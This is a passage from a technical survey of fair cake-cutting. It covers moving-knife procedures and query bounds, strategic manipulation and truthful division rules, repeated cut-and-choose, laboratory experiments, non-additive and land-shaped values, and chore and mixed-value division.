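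In 1995 Brams, Taylor and Zwicker left open whether any moving-knife scheme could prevent envy among five agents. Saberi and Wang's procedure answered this for shares that may consist of several pieces. The anchor proof nearly answers it for connected shares, since one cut slides, the others follow continuously and an agent calls. But the agents cannot place the other cuts with a fixed number of marks, because the right length for each main piece depends on the other lengths and on several agents' values. The proof finds these lengths with further uses of the intermediate value theorem. With real knives, the anchor would have to stop at every position while the other knives completed their own movement.

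As it stands, the proof does not provide a moving-knife step in Brânzei and Nisan's sense. If a five-agent procedure did fit their definition, their simulation theorem would reduce the number of queries to O(log 1/ε) for values within fixed limits. No known result rules this out.

### An inference about seven agents

Combining the two main theorems of this section suggests that no such procedure exists for seven or more agents. Suppose a moving-knife protocol in Brânzei and Nisan's sense always gave seven agents connected, envy-free shares. By their theorem, a query protocol could then find an ε-envy-free division with O(log 1/ε) queries. But seven agents need at least on the order of ε^(−1/3) queries, which is more than any constant multiple of log 1/ε once ε is small enough.

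Brânzei and Nisan had earlier conjectured that four agents would need Ω(1/ε) queries, and noted that this would rule out a connected moving-knife procedure for four or more agents. The O(log 1/ε) protocol for four agents refutes the conjecture, but where the query count is high, it still rules out such a procedure.

The two theorems can be combined only if they apply to the same cakes. The simulation requires values per unit of length to stay between two positive constants, so a lower bound that relied on ever more extreme values would not contradict it. Mackenzie and Suzuki meet this requirement by proving their bound for values between constants that depend on the number of agents but not on ε. Their bound also holds when the referee can ask about any point and cut anywhere, which is at least as much freedom as the simulation uses.

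The simulated protocol also gives each agent exactly one connected interval when ε is less than a seventh. It makes at most six cuts for seven agents, which leaves at most seven intervals. If one agent received two of them, another would receive none and would envy somebody by at least a seventh of the cake's value, which is more than ε.

The Lipschitz constant may grow as ε shrinks, because the hard cakes change with ε and the knives might move faster on them. The simulation might then need more queries, but the number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of the constant. Even if the constant grew as a power of 1/ε, the total would stay at O(log 1/ε) and the contradiction would remain.

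The inference does not cover every procedure that could reasonably be called a moving-knife procedure. A brittle procedure, like the modified version of Austin's, could be exact with perfect knives and still have no accurate simulation. A procedure could also use a number of steps that depends on the agents' values, or require some knives to complete a whole movement for each position of another knife, as the anchor proof does. The inference also does not apply to disconnected shares. For six agents, the known bounds on the number of queries are too far apart to support a conclusion either way.

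## What agents gain and risk by using knowledge of each other

A safe strategy depends only on an agent's own values, so it doesn't use what she knows about the others. An agent with such knowledge can instead look for a *best reply*, the strategy that gets her the most if the others behave as she expects. A best reply can get her more than a safe strategy would, but it can also get her less if her expectation is wrong.

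When Ann cuts for Ben in cut-and-choose, her safe cut at 3 gives her 30. A cut just short of 4, his halfway point, gives her nearly 40 if he takes the right side, but only about 20 if she has misjudged him and he takes the left. The two sides always add up to 60, so she stands to gain as much as she could lose. She can expect more on average from the bolder cut if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to take the right side.

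The single moving knife offers her better odds. Ann can safely call at 2 and get a share worth 20. If Ben and Cara play safely, neither calls before 3, so Ann can wait until just before 3 and take nearly 30. If someone else stops the knife at 2.5, she has to divide the rest, worth 35 to her, with one other agent and can count on only 17.5. In the worst case, someone calls just before she does and she can count on little more than 15. Waiting could gain her nearly 10 and lose her at most 5, so it increases her share on average if she is more than one-third sure that nobody will call before her.

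In the last-diminisher protocol, Ann can sometimes make the same gain with no risk. Suppose Cara marks 4, Ben moves the mark to 3, and Ann goes last. Her safe strategy is to trim the piece to 2. But she can see the mark at 3 and nobody can trim after her, so if she trims to just under 3, she is certain to get nearly 30.

Theorists often set such behaviour aside by assuming, as Brams, Jones and Klamler do, that agents maximise the least they can be sure of. Walsh, in *Online cake cutting*, calls this a common assumption and uses the term "weakly truthful" for procedures in which an agent does at least as well by being honest for at least some values of the other agents. This requirement is weak. Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, prove that every proportional rule meets a condition of this kind if the agents report all their values at once,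 because the others may have exactly the same values as Ann, and then no report can get her more than 1/n.

The assumption is plausible for a cautious agent among strangers. It is less plausible for heirs who grew up together, or for countries dividing land after a war, because they usually know what the others want. Brânzei and Miltersen's 2013 paper *Equilibrium Analysis in Cake Cutting* gives the example of the countries and works out what happens in the single moving-knife protocol when everyone has this knowledge.

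### When all the agents know one another's values

In their game, each agent chooses a threshold for each round before the knife starts, and calls when the piece to the left of the knife reaches her threshold for that round. A fixed order of the agents settles ties. A set of thresholds is a *pure Nash equilibrium* if no agent can get a better piece by changing only her own thresholds.

If every agent gives some value to every stretch of cake, each equilibrium produces a connected envy-free division of the whole cake. In every round but the last, at least two agents must call at the same moment, because a lone caller could wait slightly longer and get more. Now suppose that an agent envied the holder of another piece. If that piece went earlier than her own, she could have called just before its holder did. If it went later, she could have stayed silent until that round and then called just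 before the piece was complete. The cuts would have stayed where they were, because whenever she gave up a piece, another agent who called at the same moment would have taken it. Either way she could have done better, so the thresholds were not in equilibrium.

The converse also holds. Any connected envy-free division is the result of some equilibrium, provided that the order for settling ties matches the order of the pieces. Each agent sets her threshold for a round to her own value of the piece that should go in that round. On the example cake, cuts at 2.4 and 4.8 give Ann, Ben and Cara 24 each without envy. The thresholds for this division are:

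| | Round 1: [0, 2.4] | Round 2: [2.4, 4.8] |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 24 | 24 |
| Ben | 14 | 24 |
| Cara | 12 | 24 |

All three call at 2.4, and Ann wins the tie. Ben and Cara then both call at 4.8, and Ben wins. Ann cannot gain by waiting, because Ben would then take [0, 2.4] and leave her nothing better.

The result is fairer than that of honest play, which left one agent envious, but these thresholds are not safe. Ben calls in the first round for a piece worth only 14 to him, less than his fair share of 20, because he relies on Ann to call at the same moment and win the tie. If she doesn't call, he has to take the piece.

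The agents also have to agree on which equilibrium to play. Cuts at 3 and 5, with Ann on the left, Cara in the middle and Ben on the right, are also envy-free and give them 30, 25 and 20. Ann would prefer this division, while Ben would prefer the other one. To set the right thresholds, each agent has to know where the cuts will fall, which depends on all three agents' values.

The tie-breaking order also matters. If only Ann and Ben share the cake and Ann wins ties, any cut from 3 to 4 can be an equilibrium. If Ben wins ties, he gets the left piece. He is content with it only if the cut is at 4 or beyond, and Ann is content with the right piece only if the cut is at 3 or before, so no pure equilibrium exists. Brânzei and Miltersen avoid this problem by allowing small errors. Under any tie-breaking rule, some set of thresholds produces a division in which nobody envies another agent by more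 than ε or can gain more than ε by changing her thresholds. With these thresholds, the rivals plan to call immediately after the intended winner instead of at the same moment.

These results depend on agents using simple strategies. If agents could also base their thresholds on who has already left, the game might have no envy-free equilibrium.

### Can a rule make honesty the best reply?

A referee could try to remove the temptation to lie by choosing a *truthful*, or strategy-proof, rule. Under such a rule, no agent can gain by lying, even if she knows what the others will report. Giving Ann the whole cake whatever anyone says is truthful, and known results suggest that it is hard to find a much better truthful rule.

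*A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting* (Brânzei and Miltersen, 2015) shows that every deterministic truthful protocol using Robertson–Webb queries is a dictatorship when there are two agents, and gives at least one agent no cake when there are three or more, as summarised in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2019).

Agents have fewer opportunities to manipulate if they all give the referee a full description of their values at the same time, because they can't adapt later answers to what they have seen. In *Truth, Justice, and Cake Cutting* (2013), Chen, Lai, Parkes and Procaccia found a truthful and envy-free rule of this kind for agents who value all the cake they want equally per unit of length and the rest at nothing. The rule may throw some cake away. They asked whether a deterministic rule could do the same for agents whose values, like those in the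 example, are constant on each of several slices.

Bu and colleagues proved that it cannot, even if the rule only has to be proportional and there are just two agents, who both value every part of the cake. Their proof compares six cases. The version below uses a cake of length 4 and leaves out amounts that can be made arbitrarily small.

1. Ann and Ben both report even values, worth 1 per unit of length. Each must get a length of 2. Call Ann's part L and Ben's part R.
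2. Ben now wants only R, while Ann's values are still even. He must get exactly R. He could get it by claiming even values, and if he got a length of more than 2, an even-valued Ben would make this report in case 1.
3. Ben still wants only R, and Ann values R three times as highly as L. Ben needs half of R, so Ann gets at most a length of 1 from R. To reach half the cake's value, she also needs a length of 1 from L. She can't get more than 2 in total, because an even-valued Ann would then make this report in case 2. Call her two parts L′ and R′.
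4. Ben still wants only R. Ann wants L′, wants R′ a little, and doesn't care about the rest. She could get both parts by reporting as in case 3, so the rule must give them to her. Ben gets a length of at most 1 from R.
5. Ann's values are even again. Ben wants R and, very slightly less, L′. As in case 2, he gets R and she gets L.
6. Ann has her values from case 4 and Ben has his from case 5. Ben gets a length of at most 1 from R, because otherwise he would make this report in case 4. Ann could get all of L by claiming even values, so the rule must give her L′. Ben is left with a share worth about 1 of a cake worth about 3 to him, which is less than half.

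The contradiction remains even if the rule can throw cake away, and even if it only has to guarantee each agent 48.8% of the cake. It also remains if we only require that honest reports always form a Nash equilibrium, because any false report by Ben would be the honest report of someone with different values. So if honesty is Ann's best reply to every honest report, it is also her best reply to every lie.

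One way around the theorem is to restrict the agents' tastes. For example, a truthful envy-free rule exists if every agent's value per unit of length only falls from left to right. Another way is to use chance. The referee can divide every stretch on which all the reported values are constant into n equal strips and hand them out at random. Each agent then expects exactly 1/n of the cake's value whatever anyone reports, so lying doesn't change her average, but she also can't expect more than 1/n by being honest.

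### Lies that can never hurt the liar

Bu and colleagues therefore propose a weaker standard, modelled on cut-and-choose. In that protocol, the chooser has no reason to lie, and the cutter might gain from a dishonest cut but always risks getting less than half. A rule is *risk-averse truthful* if every lie that could help an agent could also leave her worse off than honesty would. This excludes rules that allow a lie that sometimes helps and never hurts, since even a very cautious agent would tell it.

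Rules that look harmless can allow such lies. Suppose the referee hands out the equal strips in a fixed order, with Cara always getting the rightmost one. On the example cake, the reported values change at 2, 4 and 5, which divides the cake into four stretches, and Cara's strips are worth 20 to her in total. Only her values change at 4. If she claims that her values are even throughout, the referee treats [2, 5] as one stretch and gives her [4, 5], which is worth 20 to her, and her total rises to 30. The lie can't hurt her whatever the others report, because her values never fall from left to right, so the rightmost third of any stretch is worth at least a third of that stretch's value to her.

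Changing the order of the agents from one stretch to the next fixes this. Cara can no longer tell which strip of a merged stretch will be hers, because that depends on how many stretches the others' reports create to the left of it. The changed rule is risk-averse truthful and envy-free.

The single moving knife has the same weakness when the threshold stays at 1/n of the whole cake and the referee works out the calls from full reports. Ann's true values are 10 for every slice. Suppose she reports 15 for the first slice, 5 for the second and 10 for each of the others. Her first call is still at 2. If another agent has already taken [0, 1], an honest Ann would call at 3 and get 20. With the false report, she calls at 3.5 and gets 25, which is half of what was left and what she would have gotten under the version with an adjusted threshold. She never waits for more than half of the remainder,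 so she never gets less than she would by reporting honestly.

The same false report is a counterexample to Brams, Jones and Klamler's claim that a liar in their equitable procedure always risks getting less than 1/n. The procedure gives Ann a connected piece worth at least 20 by her report, and every such piece is also worth at least 20 by her true valuation.

Bu and colleagues also designed a rule for connected shares under which any lie that could help an agent could also leave her with less than her proportional share. Each agent reports the marks that divide the cake into n pieces she values equally. In the first round, the agent with the leftmost first mark takes the piece up to it. In the second round, the remaining agent with the leftmost second mark takes the piece from the last cut to that mark, and so on. On the example cake, the marks are at 2 and 4 for Ann, 3 and 5 for Ben, and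 4 and 5 for Cara. Ann takes [0, 2]. Ben and Cara tie at 5. The winner of the tie gets [2, 5], worth 30 to either, and the other gets [5, 6], worth 20. If Ann moved her first mark to 2.9 in the hope of a larger piece, another agent with a first mark at 2.8 could take the first piece, and Ann might end up with half of the rest, worth 16 to her. The rule protects proportional shares but doesn't prevent envy, since Ann values [2, 5] at 30, more than her own piece.

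Agents often know something about some of the others and nothing about the rest. In *It's Not All Black and White*, Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) measure how many other agents' reports a liar must know to lie without risk. The number is zero for the moving knife with a fixed threshold, and one for both the version with an adjusted threshold and a risk-averse truthful variant by Bu and colleagues. It is n − 1, or every other agent's report, for the equal strips in changing order. It is also n − 1 for a more efficient rule, which ranks the agents by a formula whose result any change in a report can change, then chooses the proportional division that is best for the first agent, then for the second, and so on. Both of these n − 1 rules may give out shares in many fragments. Hartman and colleagues leave open whether any proportional rule with connected shares can require a liar to know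 more than one other report.

### Temptations that are easy to see

The economists Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill suggested in 2019 that people mostly compare the extreme outcomes of lying and honesty instead of searching through every possible lie. A profitable lie is an *obvious manipulation* if its best possible outcome is better than honesty's best, or its worst is better than honesty's worst. Ortega and Segal-Halevi tested the classic protocols and found that most of them allow obvious manipulations.

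In cut-and-choose, if Ann cuts honestly at 3, she gets 30 whichever piece the other agent chooses. Cutting at 4 could get her 40, which is more than she can get honestly, so it is an obvious manipulation. Under Selfridge and Conway's protocol, the first agent can't get more than two thirds of the cake by cutting honestly, because one of her three equal pieces always goes to someone else. If she instead cuts one huge piece and two tiny ones, she could keep the whole huge piece.

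The moving knife fails because Ann knows, once it has reached 2, that being honest will get her exactly 20, but that she could get almost everything if she and the others stay silent.

The temptation to lie disappears if all the agents mark the cake at the same time instead of watching a knife, a version Ortega and Segal-Halevi call *leftmost leaves*. Ann marks 2 without knowing where the other marks are. Ben and Cara might both leave with slivers from the left end, and she would then get nearly the whole cake. No lie can improve on that best case, or on her worst case of 20.

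In the later rounds, the referee must also ask the remaining agents to mark equal fractions of what is left, rather than 1/n of the original cake. Otherwise, after someone has taken [0, 1], an honest Ann would mark a piece worth 20 when she could be sure of 25, and waiting for the 25 would be an obvious manipulation.

Bu and colleagues, by contrast, classify the original moving knife as not obviously manipulable. The two papers are consistent because Bu and colleagues assume that the agents report all their values before the knife starts, when an honest Ann can still hope for nearly the whole cake. They also show that their own envy-free rule is obviously manipulable, although every helpful lie carries a risk. Under that rule, honesty always gives exactly 1/n, while a lucky lie can bring much more. Obvious manipulability therefore depends more on how easily people will think of a lie than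 on how dangerous the lie is.

### Learning the chooser's values from one cake to the next

Even if Ann knows nothing about Ben's preferences at first, she can learn a lot about them by dividing the same kind of cake with him every day. Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024) study cut-and-choose repeated over T identical cakes in *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting*. If Ben always takes the side he prefers, Ann learns from each choice whether his halfway point is to the left or right of her cut, and she can narrow down its location by repeatedly halving the range.

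| Cake | Ann's cut | Ben takes | Ann's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | right | 30 |
| 2 | 4.5 | left | 15 |
| 3 | 3.75 | right | 37.5 |
| 4 | 4.125 | left | 18.75 |
| 5 | 3.9375 | right | 39.375 |

While she searches, she averages only about 28 over the first five cakes, less than the 30 she could have had each time. If she then stays at 3.9375, she breaks even on the sixth cake and gains more than 9 on each later cake. In general, her total shortfall compared with knowing Ben's halfway point from the start grows only with the logarithm of T.

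Ben still gets at least half of every cake by his own values, so he never envies Ann. She envies him on the second and fourth cakes, but stops once she settles on a cut just short of his halfway point. Ben then loses only the extra above half that a chooser normally gets when the cutter knows nothing about his preferences.

The chooser can defend himself by sometimes taking the side he likes less, which hides his preferences but gives up some value. If his total loss from this over T rounds grows no faster than T^α, for some α below 1 that Ann knows, she can keep her total shortfall to about T^((1+α)/2), so her average per round approaches what full knowledge would give her. If she doesn't know α, her average can still approach that value, but much more slowly.

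To stop her, Ben must be willing to lose more in some circumstances. Brânzei and colleagues show that he has a strategy that holds Ann's average to about half the cake, whatever she does, while keeping his own average at about half or more. Ann has a strategy that does the same to Ben. Both guarantees are for the average over many cakes, and the margin of error shrinks as T grows. On the example cake, either agent can hold the other to about 30 per cake, although a cut at 3.5 would give both 35.

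Ann can gain more from her knowledge if she is allowed to make several cuts. Suppose she wants the two ends of a cake and Ben wants the middle. With one cut she has to give up one end, but with two she can offer him the middle and keep both ends. On the example cake, extra cuts wouldn't help her, because no part worth 30 to Ben is shorter than [4, 6].

Ben's preferences are also harder to learn when Ann can make several cuts. Brânzei and Phillips (2026), in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, show that when Ann makes a fixed number of cuts, at least two, her shortfall against a Ben who always takes his favourite grows roughly with the square root of T, rather than with the logarithm of T as it does with one cut. If she may divide the cake in any way, the shortfall grows almost as fast as T, at least on the order of T/(log T)². Getting within ε of her best possible share takes on the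 order of 1/ε queries with two or more cuts, but only two queries with one cut, because Ben can mark his halfway point and Ann can pick a side.

### What people do in the laboratory

Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, tested the classic protocols on 136 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Essex. Each participant divided eight cakes, one per protocol, with one, two or three opponents. The opponents were computer programs that always played honestly, though the participants didn't know this. Participants divided each cake seven times, seeing only their own values in the first five rounds and their opponents' values as well in the last two. The researchers suggested the honest cut on screen and explained that other cuts might earn more or less. They chose the values so that a well-judged lie could earn more points than an honest cut,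 and participants' earnings depended on the points they won.

The whole cake was worth 120 points to everyone. The table compares the share that honest play guarantees with the participants' average points, and gives the percentage of rounds in which the participant envied an opponent. The moving-knife protocol in the table is the version with simultaneous marks.

| Protocol | Agents | Guaranteed by honesty | Average, opponents' values hidden | Average, values shown | Rounds with envy |
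|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, participant cuts | 2 | 60 | 77 | 87 | 7% |
| Both mark a half, cut midway | 2 | 60 | 84 | 88 | 18% |
| Selfridge–Conway | 3 | 40 | 44 | 49 | 29% |
| Last diminisher | 3 | 40 | 40 | 46 | 49% |
| Moving knife | 3 | 40 | 48 | 45 | 64% |
| Last diminisher | 4 | 30 | 41 | 43 | 55% |
| Moving knife | 4 | 30 | 23 | 25 | 77% |
| Even–Paz halving | 4 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 93% |

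Participants manipulated every protocol, and did so more often as the rounds went on. Manipulation worked well in cut-and-choose, where their average score rose from 68 points in the first round to 82 in the fifth, before they had seen the opponent's values, and to 89 in the seventh. In two of the four-agent protocols, however, participants averaged less than the 30 points they could have guaranteed themselves by marking honestly, even when they could see everyone's values.

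Many of the mistakes were avoidable. Suppose Ann cuts at 3.5 and Ben takes the right side. If she cuts further left next time, an opponent with the same values will take the right side again, and she will get less than before. In cut-and-choose, only 61% of the participants' later cuts avoided such errors, and only 32 of the 133 people whose cuts the researchers could analyse never made one.

Despite the lying, the three protocols that prevent envy among honest agents produced much less envy than the others. Some of the remaining envy came from poor cuts, but a lie that gets an agent a better share can also leave her envious. Kyropoulou and colleagues construct a cake on which the first agent in Selfridge and Conway's protocol raises the value of her share from a third to nearly four ninths by cutting dishonestly, while an opponent's share becomes worth five ninths to her. The protocol guarantees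 freedom from envy only to agents who play honestly, so she gives up that guarantee in exchange for a more valuable share.

Showing participants their opponents' values reduced envy in most protocols, but with the moving knife for three agents, envy rose from 62% of rounds to 71%. This doesn't refute Brânzei and Miltersen's result that equilibria of the moving-knife game are envy-free, because the experiment did not create the conditions for an equilibrium. The opponents were programs that played honestly throughout and never adjusted to the participant.

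The evidence that people play more honestly when a protocol has no obvious manipulation is mixed. Ortega and Segal-Halevi report honest play in 44% of cases under such protocols and in 31% under the rest. With two opponents, participants manipulated the leftmost leaves protocol 29 percentage points less often than the last-diminisher protocol. But they were about as honest under Selfridge and Conway's protocol, which has an obvious manipulation, as under leftmost leaves. Ortega and Segal-Halevi have no explanation for this. The protocol may be so complicated that participants didn't notice the manipulation.

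Participants noticed the differences in envy. More than 80% rated each of the two-agent protocols as fair or very fair, compared with 47% for the last-diminisher protocol and 43% for the moving knife. When asked which protocols were the fairest, 36 people named Selfridge and Conway's and only 11 named the moving knife, but the screen had introduced Selfridge and Conway's as "Super Fair", which may have influenced them. Yet 48% said they would rather have bargained directly with the other agents, and only 29% preferred the protocols. Some of those who preferred bargaining thought it would have let whoever got the worst piece ask for more.

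## Guarantees when values do not add up, parts are unwanted or shares are unequal

The guarantee of 1/n of the cake depends on values adding up. Suppose Ann is looking for a building plot and values a connected piece of [0, 6] at the square of its length. The whole interval is worth 36 to her, but three equal pieces are worth only 4 each, a ninth of the total. If Ben and Cara value pieces the same way, no division into connected pieces gives all three more than 4.

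Under the single moving knife, Ann would now be unwise to wait for a third of the value. The left piece is worth 12 to her only once the knife reaches about 3.46. If someone else stops it at 3.4, she has to divide the remaining 2.6 with another agent and can count on only half of that length, worth about 1.7. She can play safe by planning for three pieces she values equally, calling at 2 in the first round and at 4 in the second. Anyone who takes a piece before her stops the knife at or before her mark for that round, so her share always contains one of the three pieces and is worth at least 4.

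### Maxmin and minmax

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2019), in *Guarantees in Fair Division*, ask what agents can secure when their utilities may take almost any form. They use two benchmarks, both computed from one agent's utility uᵢ over all divisions of the cake into n shares S₁, …, Sₙ:

maxminᵢ = the maximum, over all divisions, of min(uᵢ(S₁), …, uᵢ(Sₙ))

minmaxᵢ = the minimum, over all divisions, of max(uᵢ(S₁), …, uᵢ(Sₙ))

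An agent gets her maxmin if she divides the cake as well as she can and then takes the worst share. She gets her minmax if someone else divides it as badly as possible for her and she picks first. When values are additive, both equal 1/n of the cake's value to her.

Otherwise, they can differ greatly. Suppose Ann and Ben share a tonne of sand and a tonne of cement. Ann needs equal amounts of each, so x tonnes of sand and y tonnes of cement are worth 10·min(x, y) to her. Ben can use either material but not both, so the same share is worth 10·max(x, y) to him.

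| | Minmax | Division that gives it | Maxmin | Division that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | all the sand in one share, all the cement in the other | 5 | half of each material in both shares |
| Ben | 5 | half of each material in both shares | 10 | all the sand in one share, all the cement in the other |

No rule can guarantee every agent more than her maxmin, because the agents may all have the same preferences. In this example, no rule can guarantee even the maxmin to both agents. Ann needs half of each material to reach her maxmin of 5, which leaves Ben with 5, below his maxmin of 10.

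However, every agent can secure her minmax. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show this using Harold Kuhn's 1967 version of divide-and-choose for n people, which extends the lone-divider method for three.

1. One agent, the divider, makes as many shares as there are agents.
2. Each of the others names the shares she would accept.
3. The referee gives the divider and as many others as possible a share they accept, using only shares that all the unserved agents rejected.
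4. The unserved agents start again with the rest of the cake.

An agent's safe strategy is to make shares of equal value when she divides, and otherwise to accept every share worth at least her minmax and no others. If she is still unserved after some rounds, she has rejected every share that went to someone else, so each is worth less than her minmax to her. Those shares and the newly cut ones together divide the whole cake into n shares, and the best share in any such division is worth at least her minmax. At least one of the new shares must therefore be acceptable to her. If she is the divider, all the new shares have the same value to her, so they are all acceptable.

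Only the first divider can be sure of her maxmin. If Ann divides the sand and cement, she puts half of each material in each share, and each agent gets 5. If Ben divides, he separates the materials and gets 10, while Ann gets nothing of use.

The moving knife can guarantee more than the minmax when a larger share is never worse. Each agent plans n successive pieces of equal value along the knife's path, as Ann did with her building plot. The common value of these pieces lies between her minmax and her maxmin. With connected shares on an interval, the two benchmarks coincide, so no rule can give everyone a better guarantee. On other goods, the guarantee depends on the knife's path. If the "knife" pours out sand and cement at equal rates, Ann and Ben secure 5 each, which is Ann's maxmin but only Ben's minmax.

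To avoid relying on one path, Bogomolnaia and colleagues propose that agents bid the smallest total amount they would accept if they could choose its composition. The lowest bidder then picks a share of that size. Here both agents can safely bid two thirds of a tonne. If Ann wins, she takes a third of a tonne of each material, worth 3⅓. If Ben bids less and takes only cement, she still gets at least a third of a tonne of cement and all the sand. The same bid secures 6⅔ for Ben, who takes a single material if he wins. Ben secures more than he does with the pouring knife, and Ann secures less.

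### Land and the shape of a plot

An agent's minmax can be close to zero if she needs a plot of a particular shape. *Envy-Free Division of Land* (Segal-Halevi, Nitzan and colleagues, 2016) describes a square estate, 100 metres on each side, with the sea along its western edge. One partner wants to build a square house by the shore. The other cuts the estate one metre from the sea, so the western strip is too narrow for a house and the eastern plot has no shore. The first partner can choose either plot and envies nobody, but she gets far less than half of the estate's value to her.

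If two agents each value a plot only for the best square inside it, they cannot both be guaranteed half the value of a square plot, even when the land is uniform. The side lengths of two non-overlapping squares inside a larger square add up to at most its side length, so the smaller one has at most half the side length and a quarter of the area.

In *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting in Two Dimensions*, Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2015) count squares to explain how much value survives a cut. A cut down the middle of the estate leaves two rectangles of 100 by 50 metres, and two squares cover each of them. These four squares contain all the value, so at least one is worth a quarter of the estate or more to the chooser. After the cut at one metre, it takes 100 squares to cover the strip and two to cover the rest, so she can be sure of only 1/102 of the value.

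A moving knife can keep this number low. Suppose Ann and Ben both prefer the south-western quarter of the estate to any square outside it. A referee lets a square grow from that corner. The first agent to find it as good as the best square outside it calls stop and takes it, and the other gets the rest. This happens by the time the square fills the quarter, so three squares are enough to cover the land outside it and four cover the whole estate. Each agent therefore values the better of the two parts at a quarter of the estate or more. The caller values both parts equally, and the other agent finds the rest at least as good as the corner, so neither envies the other and each gets at least a quarter.

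The table gives the fractions proved for a square estate, together with the highest fraction that could possibly hold for all preferences.

| Agents | Usable plots | Fraction for each agent | Free of envy | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | squares | 1/4 | yes | 1/4 |
| 2 | rectangles at most twice as long as wide | 1/3 | yes | 1/3 |
| 3 | squares | 1/10 | yes | 1/6 |
| n | squares | 1/(4n − 4) | not always | 1/(2n) |
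| n | squares | 1/(4n²) | yes | 1/(2n) |

Two agents can each get half the value without envy if they accept plots that are compact but not rectangular. The fourth row comes from *Fair and Square* (Segal-Halevi, Nitzan and colleagues, 2015). Its procedures work like auctions in which agents bid for plots with their claims on the remaining land. An agent who bids honestly secures her fraction whatever the others do.

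The shape of the land also limits what can be guaranteed when plots must be square. On a circular island where all the value lies in a thin strip along the shore, a square plot may contain almost none of it, so even one person cannot be guaranteed a fixed fraction of the total. *Fair and Square* therefore measures each agent's share of such land against the best square she could take if she owned all of it. If n agents want squares parallel to fixed axes, each can secure 1/(8n − 6) of that value.

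Envy-freeness can also be wasteful when plots must have a particular shape. Segal-Halevi and colleagues describe a barren square estate with three pools, shared by two people who each want a square plot with as much water as possible. The pools are placed so that, in any division, at least one person gets no more than a third of the water. An envy-free division therefore gives each person at most a third, although another division would give one person two thirds and still leave the other a third.

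### Dividing a burden

If the "cake" is a chore, such as a long shift or a stretch of road to clear, each agent wants as little of it as possible. A division is proportional if each of n agents gets at most 1/n of the chore by her own measure. The moving knife still works if the stopping rule is reversed. Agents drop out as the piece to the left of the knife grows, and the last to drop out must take the piece as it stands at that moment. An agent can protect herself by dropping out when the piece reaches 1/n of the total by her measure. If she is last, she gets exactly 1/n. If someone else stays in longer, that person takes a piece that is at least 1/n by the first agent's measure, which leaves at most (n − 1)/n for the remaining n − 1 agents to divide.

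Suppose the numbers for the example cake are costs. Ann drops out at 2, Ben at 3 and Cara at 4, so Cara takes [0, 4], which costs her 20. If Ann and Ben then stay in until the piece costs half as much as the whole remainder, Ann drops out at 5 and Ben at 5.25. Ben takes [4, 5.25], which costs him 15, and Ann is left with [5.25, 6], which costs her 7.5. Cara, the first to leave with a piece, is again the one who envies, because Ann's part would have cost her only 15.

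Even–Paz halving also works for chores, with O(n log n) queries. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2017), in *On the Complexity of Chore Division*, proved that no protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor. On the chores they construct, at least a third of the agents must receive a long part with low disutility. Exchanging the roles of length and disutility turns each of these parts into a short piece of cake with high value, and Edmonds and Pruhs had already shown that such pieces are hard to find.

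Envy-free chore division took longer to develop than the cake version. The counterpart of Selfridge and Conway's trimming would be to add work to the lightest part, but it is not obvious where that work should come from. Reza Oskui solved the three-agent case. Aziz reports that Peterson and Su found a moving-knife procedure for four agents in 2002 and an unbounded protocol for any number in 2009, and that Dehghani and colleagues published the first bounded one in 2018.

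These protocols also reverse the idea of domination. An agent has an irrevocable advantage over another if she could take on the whole residue of the chore and still not envy him. If every member of a group has this advantage over everyone outside it, the members can divide the residue among themselves.

In November 2026, *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* gave a deterministic chore protocol using 2^(n log₂ n + O(n)) queries and a randomised one using O(n¹² log n) expected queries. Aziz reduced the deterministic upper bound to O(n⁷ log n), one factor of n more than for cake. His trimming method carries over because a chore can be turned into a cake by treating parts of the chore as agents and agents as pieces, and swapping length with disutility. The known lower bound for envy-free chore division is Ω(n²), even for randomised protocols.

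### Cakes that are good in some places and bad in others

A cake may be burnt in places, and some children may like the burnt parts. An estate may include land whose taxes exceed its value to one heir but not to another. In both cases, values are still additive but can be negative.

Much of the theory of proportional shares still holds when some parts of the cake are unwanted. Cut-and-choose works unchanged for two agents. Kuhn's method still guarantees each agent 1/n of the value they give the whole cake, and nobody has to reveal which parts they like. The single moving knife also works for an agent who gives the whole cake a positive value. She calls as soon as the left piece reaches 1/n of the total, so any piece that someone takes earlier is worth no more than that to her. The moving knife fails if everyone considers the whole cake a burden. They all call before the knife moves, one leaves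 with nothing, and the others must share the whole burden.

Stromquist's three-agent procedure has a similar weakness. Its proof assumes that the left piece starts out worthless and steadily gains value, so an agent who is still silent cannot yet envy the caller. If Ann gives the whole cake a negative value, the empty left piece may be the best of the three before the sword moves, and Ben and Cara may want it too. When every part is a burden, reversing the rule solves the problem because the left piece only gets worse. On a mixed cake, the left piece can get worse and then recover. *Fairly Dividing a Cake after Some Parts Were Burnt in the Oven* points out that an agent's earlier silence then no longer protects her from envying the caller.

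Agents' own knives also no longer protect them. Suppose Ann values the six slices of the example cake at 0, 20, 20, −20, 20 and 20, and the sword is at 1. For her, the points 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 each halve the value to the right of the sword, but holding her knife at any of them can leave her with a piece she values less than another. If she holds it at 2.5 and the middle knife is at 4, the rules may give her [1, 4], worth 20, while [4, 6] is worth 40. If she holds it at 3.5 or 4.5 and the middle knife is at 3, they may give her [3, 6], worth 20, while [1, 3] is worth 40.

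Barbanel and Brams's procedure fails at its first step, as an example from the same paper shows. The cake has four slices, and each agent values it at −3.

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Ben | 1 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Cara | 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

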